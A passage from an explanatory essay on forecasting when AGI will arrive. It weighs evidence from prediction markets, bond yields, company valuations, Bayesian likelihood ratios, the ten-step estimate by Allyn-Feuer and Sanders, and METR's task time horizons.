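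0.50/1.04^10 = 34 cents

Multiplying the price by 1.48 doesn't correct it, because No is also worth only 34 cents. A Yes and a No together cost $1, so No costs 34 cents only when Yes costs 66. When Yes costs between 34 and 66 cents, neither side is worth buying. A mistaken price in that range could last for years because nobody would profit by correcting it.

The problem is worse for unlikely events. If the true chance is 10%, Yes is worth 7 cents and No is worth 61 cents. A trader who knew the true chance would bet against the event only if Yes cost more than 39 cents, because No would then cost less than 61 cents. Enthusiasts could therefore push the price to nearly four times the true probability before well-informed traders had a reason to bet against them.

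Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in a 2013 study of a large set of prediction-market trades that prices matched the frequency of events fairly well when contracts were close to settling. Further ahead, contracts on unlikely events were priced too high and contracts on likely events too low. Traders could profit from these errors only if they were unusually willing to wait. There are not yet enough settled contracts to repeat the test for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

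Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes, as Kalshi has since 2024. A trader can also sell early if the price moves, although that makes the contract partly a bet on other people's opinions.

Few people trade these contracts. By June 2026, total trading on Polymarket's contract about OpenAI had reached about $78,000, so one person with a few thousand dollars could probably have moved the price. A fund with strong evidence about AGI would have had little to gain by trading there.

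Interest on stakes doesn't fix the other assumption, that a dollar is worth the same whether or not AGI arrives. Winnings are worthless if AGI kills everyone, and worth less than usual if it makes everyone rich. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI. If it arrives, there is a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone, and otherwise an extra dollar is worth half as much as usual. A Yes share is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, compared with 0.50 for a No share. The two are equally attractive when Yes is priced at 0.20/0.70, or about 29 cents, even though everyone believes the chance is 50%.

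The bias can also go the other way. A translator who expects to lose their job to AGI would value a dollar more if AGI arrived, and might buy Yes shares as insurance even at a price above the probability of AGI.

### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds avoid some of these difficulties. Far more money is at stake, the bonds pay interest, and their payouts don't depend on a definition of AGI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected transformative AI would demand much higher interest rates, whether they expected it to bring abundance or extinction.

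People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, has to rise to attract them. Economists often summarise this with the Ramsey rule:

r ≈ ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term ρ is how strongly people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later, partly because they might not live to enjoy it. The term θ is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

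Chow and colleagues use ρ = 1% and θ = 1 as a simple case. With growth of 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%, which is close to normal for a rich country. With growth of 30% a year, it is 31%. At 1% growth, adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate from 2% to about 7%. The range of estimates they cite implies values of θ from 0.5 to 5, so growth of 30% could mean a real interest rate from 16% to 151%.

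To test the link, they used bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and several other countries whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly. For a wider comparison, they used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries and subtracted the inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth over the next ten years, and they tended to rise when those expectations rose. Unexpected waves of valuable patents had a similar effect.

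The evidence for very long periods is much thinner than the number of countries suggests. The US series begins in 1999, so by 2022 only four year-end rates could be compared with a full twenty years of later growth, and those twenty-year periods overlap almost completely. None of the data comes from an economy growing at close to 30% a year because of a new technology.

### How much probability a bond can hide

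In their original 2023 post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a similar argument from interest rates and share prices.

But the Ramsey rule describes growth that people are sure of. If they think transformative AI has some probability p of arriving before a bond matures, the effect on the interest rate is much smaller. At most, the bond's payment becomes worthless to its owner in the cases where AI arrives, and keeps its normal value in the rest. The bond is then worth 1 − p times its usual price, which raises the yearly interest rate on a bond lasting T years by no more than

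−ln(1 − p)/T

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.3 points |

These are the largest possible increases, in percentage points. If AI arrived five years before the bond matured and consumption then grew by 30% a year, a dollar would keep about 27% of its usual value when θ is 1, so the increase would be smaller.

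At the start of 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. To interpret those rates, we need to know what they would be if nobody expected transformative AI, and past rates span a wide range. The ten-year rate was above 4% in 2000 and about −1% in 2021, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

If investors gave transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years and bond prices fully reflected this, the ten-year rate without that expectation would have to be about −5%, far outside the historical range. For a 25% chance, it would be about −1%, which is possible but strange outside an emergency like the pandemic. For a 10% chance, it would be about 1%, which is ordinary. Over thirty years, even a 25% chance is compatible with an ordinary rate of 1.5%.

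Bond prices are good evidence that investors do not expect an economic transformation by 2036. But they can't be used to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and most of the models based on past failures give estimates within that range. They also provide very little evidence about the chance over thirty or fifty years, the periods for which Chow and colleagues first used them.

### Whether transformative AI would raise interest rates

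All of this assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth includes new things to buy as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing has an excellent reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. They accept that the link could also break if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours, since growth that lifted everyone equally wouldn't make them feel richer. Expected extinction would still raise rates in either case.

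Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. If owners of AI companies become very rich and workers lose their wages, average consumption can rise sharply while most savers fear becoming poor. They would save more, and interest rates would fall. In work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy with different kinds of households. In his model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the real rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

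A year earlier, Maresca had found a reason for rates to rise. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to be rich when transformative AI arrives, because wealth then determines how much of the AI workforce each controls. They don't want to fall behind by lending at a low rate, so one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the technology exists.

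The two models make different assumptions about who gains from AI and how, which nobody can check yet. If falling rates are as plausible a response as rising ones, today's ordinary rates might be consistent with a much higher probability of AGI than the table allows. The objection is weaker if the main concern is extinction, since no version of the argument has people saving more because they expect to die.

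Investors may also be wrong. Almost all forecasters recently underestimated AI progress, and bond traders may have thought about it less than those forecasters had. Someone confident of transformative AI within twenty years could bet on higher interest rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them. They would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without waiting for AI. But they would need a great deal of money to move such a large market, and they could go bankrupt before other investors changed their minds.

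### Bond yields after model releases

Looking at how interest rates change when investors learn something new about AI avoids having to estimate what rates would otherwise be. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks.

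In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors now expect less growth, or think extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance have become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty about growth explained the fall.

Prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so an impressive new model can make investors expect less from AI. If investors had given a 20% chance to a spectacular advance and got a merely good one, yields would fall even though AI had improved. A release could also reassure people that AI was developing in a manageable way. A third possibility is that widespread use of AI could slow growth, a view held by some economists whom Andrews and Farboodi cite as background in the July 2026 revision of their paper.

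The number of major releases is small, and over several weeks bond yields also react to inflation figures, central banks and wars. Even if AI caused the whole fall, how to interpret it depends on which theory is right. Under the Ramsey rule, lower yields make transformative AI look less likely, but under Maresca's later model they could make it look more likely. The study is good evidence that investors were not steadily raising their estimates of the chance of explosive growth with each release, but it doesn't show what probability they started from.

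### Company values and capital spending

Investors in AI companies expect something large. In early November 2026, traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public. OpenAI's reported value that month was $1.25 trillion, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

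Neither value requires transformative AI. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.6 trillion and investors want a 10% yearly return. It would then have to be worth about $2.6 trillion in five years. If investors at that point pay 25 times its profits, and it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it will need revenue of about $410 billion a year. That is nearly nine times its annualised revenue in May 2026, which Wiblin put at $47 billion, but only about 0.4% of a $100 trillion world economy. An economy of that size growing at 30% a year would add $30 trillion in its first year.

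Neither high nor low share prices rule out transformative AI. Chow and colleagues give two reasons why shares are harder to interpret than bonds. Expected abundance might raise share prices while expected extinction lowers them, so the two could cancel. Faster growth also raises the interest rate investors use to value future profits. In a simple model where profits grow at the same rate as the economy, a share is worth its yearly payout divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 5% raises r − g from 3% to 6%, which halves the share's value for a given payout.

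An AI company could still do well if its profits grew much faster than everyone else's. But its shareholders might not get the money, because competitors could drive prices down or a government could take control. An AI company's value therefore depends on both how large AI's benefit is and how much of it the company can keep.

Capital spending is more informative about the next few years. Wiblin estimates that large technology companies are spending about $600 billion on AI in 2026 and would need about $600 billion in yearly revenue to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together on course to reach $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more than in December, even though much better chips were available. Wiblin concludes that the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current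 trends continue for another couple of years.

Sarma and colleagues count this investment as a real signal because the companies making it have a lot to lose. It strongly suggests that they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and it makes further growth in training compute more likely. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because a company can rationally spend heavily on something it thinks is unlikely. If AGI would be worth $20 trillion to the first company to build it, a 5% chance of being first would be worth $1 trillion.

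## How to calculate the update from existing AI

Many people expect AGI soon because companies are already building it. That reason combines three facts that are each evidence: a very large effort to build AGI exists, its products can already do much of what AGI would have to do, and well-informed people are betting money and careers on its success. Most starting probabilities already reflect at least one of these facts, so a forecaster who counts it again will be too confident.

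### Which starting points already include the evidence

| Starting point | Size of the effort | What AI can do | Informed bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | Only that a serious field exists | No | No |
| Growth in researchers | Yes | No | No |
| Growth in training compute | Yes | No | Partly, through forecast spending |
| Log-uniform model with measured gains in algorithms | Yes | Partly | Partly |
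| AI author survey | Up to October 2023 | Up to October 2023 | Up to October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Up to May 2026 | Up to May 2026 | Up to May 2026 |
| Metaculus and market prices | Up to the day of the forecast | Up to the day of the forecast | Up to the day of the forecast |

The expert panel gave its 33% in spring 2026, so a forecaster who starts from that figure should update only on developments since May. Suppose the forecaster judges today's systems to be 20 times as probable if AGI will arrive within twenty years as if it won't. Multiplying the panel's odds by 20 would give 91%, but the ratio for developments since May should be much smaller than 20.

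Davidson admits that his models leave out some of the evidence that a growing research effort provides. He counts more researchers as more attempts to build AGI, but people also join a field because it is making progress, so rapid growth is evidence that earlier research went well. A forecaster could raise the estimate a little to allow for this, but the correction mostly disappears once they look at the progress itself, because they then learn little more from the growth.

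The same goes for the bets, since investors and engineers commit to AI largely because of what they have seen it do. Wiblin takes the companies' fast-growing revenue as a strong sign that customers get real value from AI, so revenue is another measure of what the products can do. Investment also pays for larger training runs, so it already raises the forecast in any model that counts compute. The bets add only what insiders know and the public doesn't, such as results from unreleased models.

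### The calculation

The calendar-year model gives a 5.1% chance of AGI within twenty years and includes nothing about what AI can do, so the full likelihood ratio applies to it. A probability of 5.1% is odds of about 0.054 to 1. With a ratio of 20, the calculation is

0.054 × 20 ≈ 1.07

Odds of 1.07 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 52%. The table shows the results for other ratios and for the two ends of Davidson's preferred range.

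| First-trial probability | Starting probability, 20 years | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.8% | 8% | 27% | 48% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 21% | 52% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 10.6% | 37% | 70% | 86% |

Disagreement about the ratio matters roughly as much here as disagreement about the starting probability. The ratio could also be below 1. If today's systems were half as likely to exist when AGI is near as when it is far away, a starting probability of 5.1% would fall to 2.6%.

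Very strong evidence makes the starting probability irrelevant. Davidson points out that nobody needs a base rate for the release of the next iPhone once its date is public. With a ratio of 50, the answer still ranges from 48% to 86% depending on the starting probability, so evidence about AGI would have to be much stronger for forecasters to ignore base rates.

### How to argue for a ratio

A forecaster has to estimate the likelihood ratio by judging how probable systems like today's would be in 2026 if AGI were near, and how probable they would be if it were a century off. The ratio can't be calculated from past cases, because there is no record of other civilisations that built similar systems and then reached AGI ten or a hundred years later. If the prior already accounts for researchers and compute, both estimates should take those as given.

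A forecaster might answer 60% to the first question and 1.2% to the second, a ratio of 50. The forecaster can't use that ratio directly, because the alternative to AGI within twenty years includes AGI in thirty years as well as AGI in three hundred. Systems like today's would be less surprising if AGI were thirty years away than if it were three hundred, so the forecaster also needs a figure for the middle period. This example uses 12% for that period, and all three figures are illustrative.

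| When AGI arrives | Starting probability | Chance of systems like today's | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 5.1% | 60% | 51.7% |
| In 20 to 100 years | 16.2% | 12% | 32.5% |
| Later or never | 78.7% | 1.2% | 15.8% |

Each row's final probability is its starting probability times the chance of seeing systems like today's if that row is correct, divided by the sum of these products for all three rows. The ratio of 50 against a distant date falls to about 20 against all dates beyond twenty years taken together.

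The result depends heavily on the 1.2%. Raising it to 6% lowers the chance of AGI within twenty years from 52% to 32%. The history of chess programs is a good reason to hesitate before choosing a very low figure. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but the programs that beat every human at it could do nothing else. If AI can master many hard tasks without coming close to AGI, today's systems could easily exist a century before AGI does.

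The ratio also depends on how the forecaster describes the evidence. It will be too high if the description covers only AI's successes, such as "AI that proves famous theorems", because these favour an early date more than the whole record does, and too low if it covers only the failures.

Surveys provide a rough check on the ratio. Moving from 5.1% to the expert panel's 33% takes a ratio of about 9. The AI author survey implies a ratio of about 15 based on the answers about tasks and 3 based on those about occupations, although respondents gave those answers before most of today's systems existed. The respondents didn't calculate this way, and their definitions of AGI differ from Davidson's. Still, anyone who proposes a ratio of 50 should explain why the experts have reacted so much less.

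### When solved problems are evidence about unsolved ones

A sceptic can accept that AI has mastered most of what AGI requires and still give AGI a very low probability, if the remaining abilities are independent of those already mastered. Davidson illustrates this with a model in which AGI needs several independent abilities. He gives each one Laplace's 50% chance of success in 1956, then counts 64 years of failure for every ability still missing in 2020.

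| Abilities still missing in 2020 | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Chance of AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Each missing ability multiplies the chance of AGI by 20% for 2036, or by 61% for 2120. With three abilities missing, the chance by 2036 is 0.8%, whether AGI needed only those three from the start or needed 1,000 and researchers have achieved 997. If the abilities are independent, the 997 successes are no evidence about the last three. Davidson uses this case to show how extreme the assumption of independence is.

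The low figures also depend on knowing that several abilities are missing. Davidson ran another version in which AGI needed 100 abilities, assuming only that at least one was missing. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same as in his ordinary model. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because needing many abilities moves probability from the earliest decades to later ones.

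Successes become informative when the abilities share a cause. Imagine that AGI needs ten abilities, and that the world is either easy or hard. In an easy world, researchers would have achieved each ability by now with a probability of 80%, and in a hard world with a probability of 20%. They have achieved seven. Each success is four times as probable in the easy world, and each failure is four times as probable in the hard one, so the likelihood ratio for the easy world is

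4^7 / 4^3 = 4^4 = 256

This treats the ten results as separate pieces of evidence. But developers may have achieved all seven abilities with a single technique, such as training very large networks on text. Once that technique had produced the first few, the others would have been unsurprising in either world. If the ten results carry only as much information as two separate ones, the exponent shrinks to a fifth of its size:

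4^(4 × 2/10) = 4^0.8 ≈ 3

Success at the solved abilities is therefore evidence about the missing ones only if the two share causes. But the more causes the solved abilities share with each other, the fewer independent pieces of evidence they provide.

The ratios of 256 and 3 update the odds that we live in the easy world, not the odds of AGI by a given date, because AGI could still take a long time in an easy world. If the chance of AGI within twenty years is 60% in the easy world and 2% in the hard one, a starting forecast of 5.1% implies a starting probability of about 5% for the easy world. A ratio of 256 raises the easy world's probability to 94% and the chance of AGI within twenty years to 56%. A ratio of 3 raises the chance of AGI to only just over 10%. The same seven successes can support either forecast, depending on how independent they are of one another.

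### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, based the forecast in their essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* on a list of requirements. Their definition of transformative AGI is very demanding. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and it must be in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of meeting each requirement, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

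| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
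| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

If a forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, those probabilities must average 79% to give a total of 10%, and 93% to give a total of 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it would be unfair if they had overlooked other routes to AGI, or had estimated each step without assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, but they believe they made neither mistake. Their steps do not depend on a particular algorithm. They assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world does today, but would face a greater risk of regulation and war.

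The figure is low partly because of the event chosen. AGI in Davidson's sense is software, so it needs neither robots nor a huge expansion of chip production. Leaving out those two steps raises the product to 1.4%.

Critics replied that success at one step can make up for failure at another. A much better algorithm needs less computation, so AGI would be cheaper to run and need fewer chips. Requiring success at every step leaves out futures in which a great success at one step makes another unnecessary. One critic also doubted that learning speed was much of an obstacle, since people learn most physical skills within ten years and developers can train thousands of copies of an AI system at once.

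The strongest objection was to the lowest figure, 16%, which relies on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. That is at least 100,000 times the figure Davidson took from Carlsmith. The critic argued that if the higher estimate were right, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with a thousand neurons. Here, existing AI is direct evidence about one of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their 60% for algorithms by arguing that twenty years is a short time, that much easier problems were taking longer, and that AI scientists have often been overconfident. They accepted that a higher figure would be reasonable.

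If the steps tend to be easy or hard together, that could change the total far more than any of these corrections. The probabilities of the five technical steps at the top of the list multiply to about 1%, the same as for five independent steps with a 40% chance each. Now suppose there is a 40% chance of an easy world, where each step has a 90% chance of success, and a 60% chance of a hard world, where each has a 7% chance. Each step still has about a 40% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now about 24%.

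In this example, success at the first step raises the chance of the second from 40% to 81%, and later steps become more likely still. The essay's figures for the second to fifth steps are 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. They make sense only if success at one step is weak evidence about the next, or if the later steps are very hard even in an easy world.

The two views also lead to very different updates. Under the essay's figures, becoming certain of the first two steps would raise the total probability only from 0.4% to 1.7%. In the example with shared difficulty, success at the first two steps raises the chance of completing all five from 24% to 72%.

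### What a visible gap rules out

Existing systems can lower a forecast as well as raise it. Davidson wrote that AI at the time was nowhere near human performance at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and did not seem to be improving fast enough to get there within a few years. He recommends that anyone who agrees treat the next few years as if they had already passed without AGI. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 in this way, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

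How many years a forecaster can rule out depends on the size of the gap between existing AI and transformative AI, how fast it is closing and how steady that progress will be. Confidence in those judgements matters too, since a forecaster who is only 70% sure that transformative AI won't arrive in the next two years should remove only part of the probability they gave to those years.

At the end of 2026, ruling out AGI for the next two years lowers the calendar-year model's chance of AGI by 2046 from 5.1% to 4.6%. If compute grows fast, the log-uniform model's chance falls further, from 25% to 19%, because much of the growth in compute comes in the next few years.

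A forecaster can make the upward and downward updates in the same calculation. In the three-row table above, the first two years account for about half a percentage point of the 5.1%. Ruling them out lowers the final figure from 52% to 49%, and ruling out the first ten years lowers it to 34%. So the weaknesses of current AI are a strong reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but they affect a twenty-year forecast much less unless they are likely to last for most of that time.

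### Updates a forecaster can see coming

Many people raise their estimates each time a better AI model comes out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, asks when this is rational. He writes about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but his reasoning applies equally to the probability of AGI by a given date.

An estimate can be reasonable even if you know which way it will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to be 100% sure after reading the newspaper. They shouldn't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will report a different winner and their estimate will fall to zero. The average of the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, has to be zero.

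Carlsmith gives another example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so one mile ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then be 10%. This rise is predictable but small, and it balances the one-in-five chance that a sign will reduce your risk to zero.

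A forecaster should never give more than a 1/x chance that their estimate will rise x-fold. For example, they should give at most a 50% chance that it will double and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

This limit can be used to check a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 raises the probability about tenfold, from 5.1% to 52%. That is reasonable only if someone who knew how much research and computation had gone into AI, but not what it had produced, would have given systems like today's no more than about a 10% chance. A ratio of 50 requires a chance of no more than 7%, and a ratio of 5 allows up to 24%. Anyone who says that today's AI is just what they expected from the growth in compute cannot also claim a large update from seeing it, so if they now think AGI is likely soon, they should have thought so before they saw it.

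Carlsmith found a mistake like this in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These numbers implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such AI existed. He realised he would be much more worried than that if he were facing such systems, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own rule, he should have given such a rise less than a 50% chance. He decided his first estimate had been wrong.

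He warns against using the rule to protect a bad estimate. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now has good reasons to say 10% should say "oops" and change the number, even if they would have thought such a large change very improbable last year. Still, a forecaster whose estimate rises with every new model should ask why it was too low each time. People who think AGI is far away should usually expect new evidence to make them more doubtful that it will come soon.

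Frequent reversals are suspicious too. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* described someone whose estimate rises from 20% to 30% and falls back ten times. Each rise should have at most a two-thirds chance of happening and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so all ten cycles together should have less than a 0.5% chance.

### Combining estimates that disagree

A forecaster who tries several methods will get several estimates, and the result depends on how they are combined. The simple average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, gives 19% when converted back to a probability. The two results differ much more, proportionally, when one estimate is extreme. For 0.1% and 20%, the simple average is 10% and the geometric method gives 1.6%. The geometric method suits cases where extreme confidence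 reflects real knowledge, while the simple average keeps more probability on an outcome that only one forecaster takes seriously.

Both ways of averaging can be wrong if the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two people each start at 5.1% and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Both reach 21%, so either average is also 21%. That is correct if they found the same evidence. But if their evidence is independent, someone who knew both pieces would multiply the starting odds by 25 and reach 57%.

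Davidson takes a weighted average of his models and increases the weight of those that gave a higher probability to what has happened so far. A forecaster could also use what AI can already do as evidence for reweighting the models. If one model had given systems like today's a 30% chance and another had given them 3%, equal starting weights would become 91% and 9%. The new weights already reflect the evidence from those systems, so also applying the full likelihood ratio would count that evidence twice.

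The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad spread of dates. A forecaster who chooses a narrow range has to believe that many equally well-informed people are wrong. Those people give broad ranges themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

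Ord thinks it is reasonable to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 by averaging their probabilities for each year. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), he still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

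Disagreement is a good reason for a wide range, but the middle of that range depends on whose forecasts we include. Adding the researchers who answered the survey question about occupations, whose median was 2116, would move the mixture much later. A wide range is also compatible with expecting transformative AI fairly soon, since Ord gives it more than an even chance within twenty years.

### How independent the methods are

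Sarma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", though they add that all the methods have significant limitations. Despite moving in the same direction, the medians from the AI author survey and Metaculus were still about 14 years apart in early 2026.

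The value of this agreement depends on how much evidence the methods share. If three methods each provided independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27, and a probability of 5.1% would rise to 59%. If all three reflected the same evidence, the ratio would stay at 3 and the probability would rise only to 14%.

The methods share much of their evidence and opinion. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters saw the same chatbots become famous within a few months of each other. Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys and the compute models before they answer. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly after major model releases. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster said it was hard to separate their own view from deference to others, because they had formed it by talking to so many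 people.

Agreement between the methods still makes some errors less likely. A quirk in a survey's wording can't explain why Metaculus moved, and Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress can't explain why thousands of researchers changed their minds. The shared shift is therefore good evidence that informed people generally took recent AI as a sign that AGI would come sooner. It is weaker evidence that they were right, and a forecaster who has already applied a likelihood ratio for those AI systems should update very little further because the methods agree.

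## What existing AI systems show about how hard AGI is

Agreement between surveys, markets and compute models can't tell a forecaster how large the likelihood ratio should be, so the ratio has to come from the AI systems themselves. Their record bears on two quantities that are easy to confuse: how much research remains before AGI, and how fast developers are getting through it. Roughly,

years until AGI = research remaining / research per year

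An unexpected proof by an AI may be a sign that AGI needs less further research than expected. An AI that doubles its developers' speed halves the remaining time to AGI, even if AGI is as hard as expected.

### Many abilities from one method

The leading models can translate, write software and prove theorems, and all these abilities come from one general recipe. Developers train a large network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. That one recipe produced so many abilities suggests that AGI won't need a separate invention for each ability.

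The coding agents of late 2025 are a useful case because people in the industry had just said what AI still lacked. As Wiblin recalls, the prevailing view that autumn was that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually from experience, or got some other major redesign. Two months later, agents were finishing substantial programming projects alone. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning in those two months. He thinks more data and computing power simply made mistakes rarer.

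Making mistakes less often can greatly increase the share of long projects an agent finishes. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. Programming agents turned out not to need an ingredient that many people thought essential, which is evidence that AGI is easier to build.

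The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence of the same kind. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. The proof refutes two assumptions on which computer scientists had built many other results. AI's strength is not mainly in searching for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI's results in Binder's count of open problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

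These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about the other abilities AGI would need. Because a computer can check a proof, a model can practise on millions of problems without anyone marking its work, and most jobs can't be practised that way.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR produces the best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving at practical work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the method in 2025, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a person, and the measurement works as follows:

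1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade.
2. It runs each AI model on every task six times.
3. It fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

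Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour one.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
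| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Between o3 and Opus 4.6 it grew 6.5-fold in ten months, doubling every 3.7 months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered that prediction much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

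The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. When it released the version of the test behind that figure, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced harder tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The exponential growth has continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

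Equal percentage increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since o3, which was already past this easier range.

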